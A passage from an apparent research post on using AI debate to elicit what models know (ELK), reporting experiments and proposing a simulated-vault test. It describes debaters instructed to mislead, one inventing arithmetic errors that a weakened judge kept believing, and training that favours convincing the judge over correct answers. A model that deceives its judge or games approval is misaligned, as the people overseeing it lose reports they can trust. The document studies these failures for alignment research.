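Bob learned the labelling task reasonably well, so the model could tell good solutions from bad ones, but he made only slow progress at convincing the judge. He had an incentive to be honest in both tasks, and he and the judge shared the ordinary concepts of mathematics, yet much of what he could learn to recognise wasn't reflected in the verdict. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge was too inconsistent to learn from or too hard to persuade. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to use debate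 for ELK, because it shows that removing the incentive to deceive doesn't guarantee that the verdict will reflect what the model knows.

They also instructed Alice to give wrong answers. She obeyed at first, and sometimes gave herself away by writing that she was "supposed to give a wrong answer". Training on the judge's votes gradually overrode the instruction, because solving the problem was the easier way to win, until her behaviour was indistinguishable from that of a model without it. With the weakened judge, they told Bob to mislead as well. He invented errors in Alice's arithmetic, and training never corrected this because the judge kept believing him. Together with what happened with the "Honest Broker" instruction, this suggests that the models' behaviour depends more on what wins than on their instructions.

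They also found that the model's reward was much higher on training problems than on new ones when they trained it on the right answers, but that the difference was smaller when they trained it against a judge. They infer that learning to convince a judge generalises more easily than learning correct mathematics, perhaps because a judge makes similar mistakes on every problem while each problem needs its own mathematics. Training might likewise favour a human simulator over a direct translator, because modelling the judge may generalise more easily than translating a complicated world. This is only an analogy, since they didn't examine whether the model contained a representation of the judge.

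### The missing experiment

None of these studies trained debaters, found out independently what they represented, and compared this with the verdict when the judge lacked the concepts. Such an experiment would come closer to the problem in ELK than any of them. It could use a simulated vault with invented physics:

1. The experimenters program some thefts to exploit an invented physical property. The simulator records where the diamond really is.
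2. They choose a judge, either a person or a weaker model, who has never encountered this property. They train the debaters to predict the camera footage and to argue in ordinary language.
3. They check the gap. If the judge still can't recognise these thefts with all the records and plenty of time, but can after lessons in the invented physics, the judge was missing the concepts.
4. Using the simulator's records, they look for internal activity in the debaters that tracks the diamond's true location. They alter this activity and check that the debaters' predictions about the diamond change accordingly.
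5. They train the debaters on the judge's verdicts and let them choose their own answers. One version has no opponent, one has an opponent, and one has both an opponent and a judge who has taken the lessons.
6. On new thefts, they repeat the internal measurements and compare them with the debaters' answers and the judge's verdicts.

A real vault would have nothing like the simulator's records, but an experiment can use them to find out what debate does without them.

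The useful cases are thefts that a debater still represents internally after training. The next table shows what the two kinds of debater would answer in those cases.

| Version | A debater that reports what it represents | A debater that predicts the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No opponent, untaught judge | "Gone" | "Present" |
| Opponent, untaught judge | "Gone" | "Gone" only if a debater can teach the judge enough during the debate |
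| Opponent, taught judge | "Gone" | "Gone" |

Suppose, using invented figures, that debaters represent 100 of these thefts and answer "gone" in 20 cases without an opponent and 70 with one. The opponent has drawn out knowledge in 50 cases where the judge began without the concepts. If the figure stays at 20, the opponent hasn't helped with this gap, even if debate works well with hidden passages. If it rises to 95 after the judge takes the lessons, the obstacle was the judge's understanding, not the debaters' knowledge.

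When the judge learns quickly, both kinds of debater say "gone", so their answers alone can't tell them apart. The experimenters would also need thefts that the debaters represent but can't explain to the judge in the time allowed. They could shorten the debates until the judge no longer follows the physics, and see whether the debaters' answers change. A debater that reports what it represents would keep saying "gone" even as it started losing.

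Training might also lead a debater to stop tracking the diamond if tracking it no longer helps the debater, and its false answers would then reflect ignorance. The experimenters could guard against this by continuing to train the debaters on predictions that depend on the diamond's location, such as what a later inspection would find.

A version of this experiment could use chess instead of invented physics. Researchers have already extracted concepts from AlphaZero that strong players lacked, and they can test a claim about a position by having a strong engine play on from it. They would still have to build a debater that can use such a concept and talk about it, since AlphaZero doesn't use language. The judges could be club players, to whom many of these concepts would be new.
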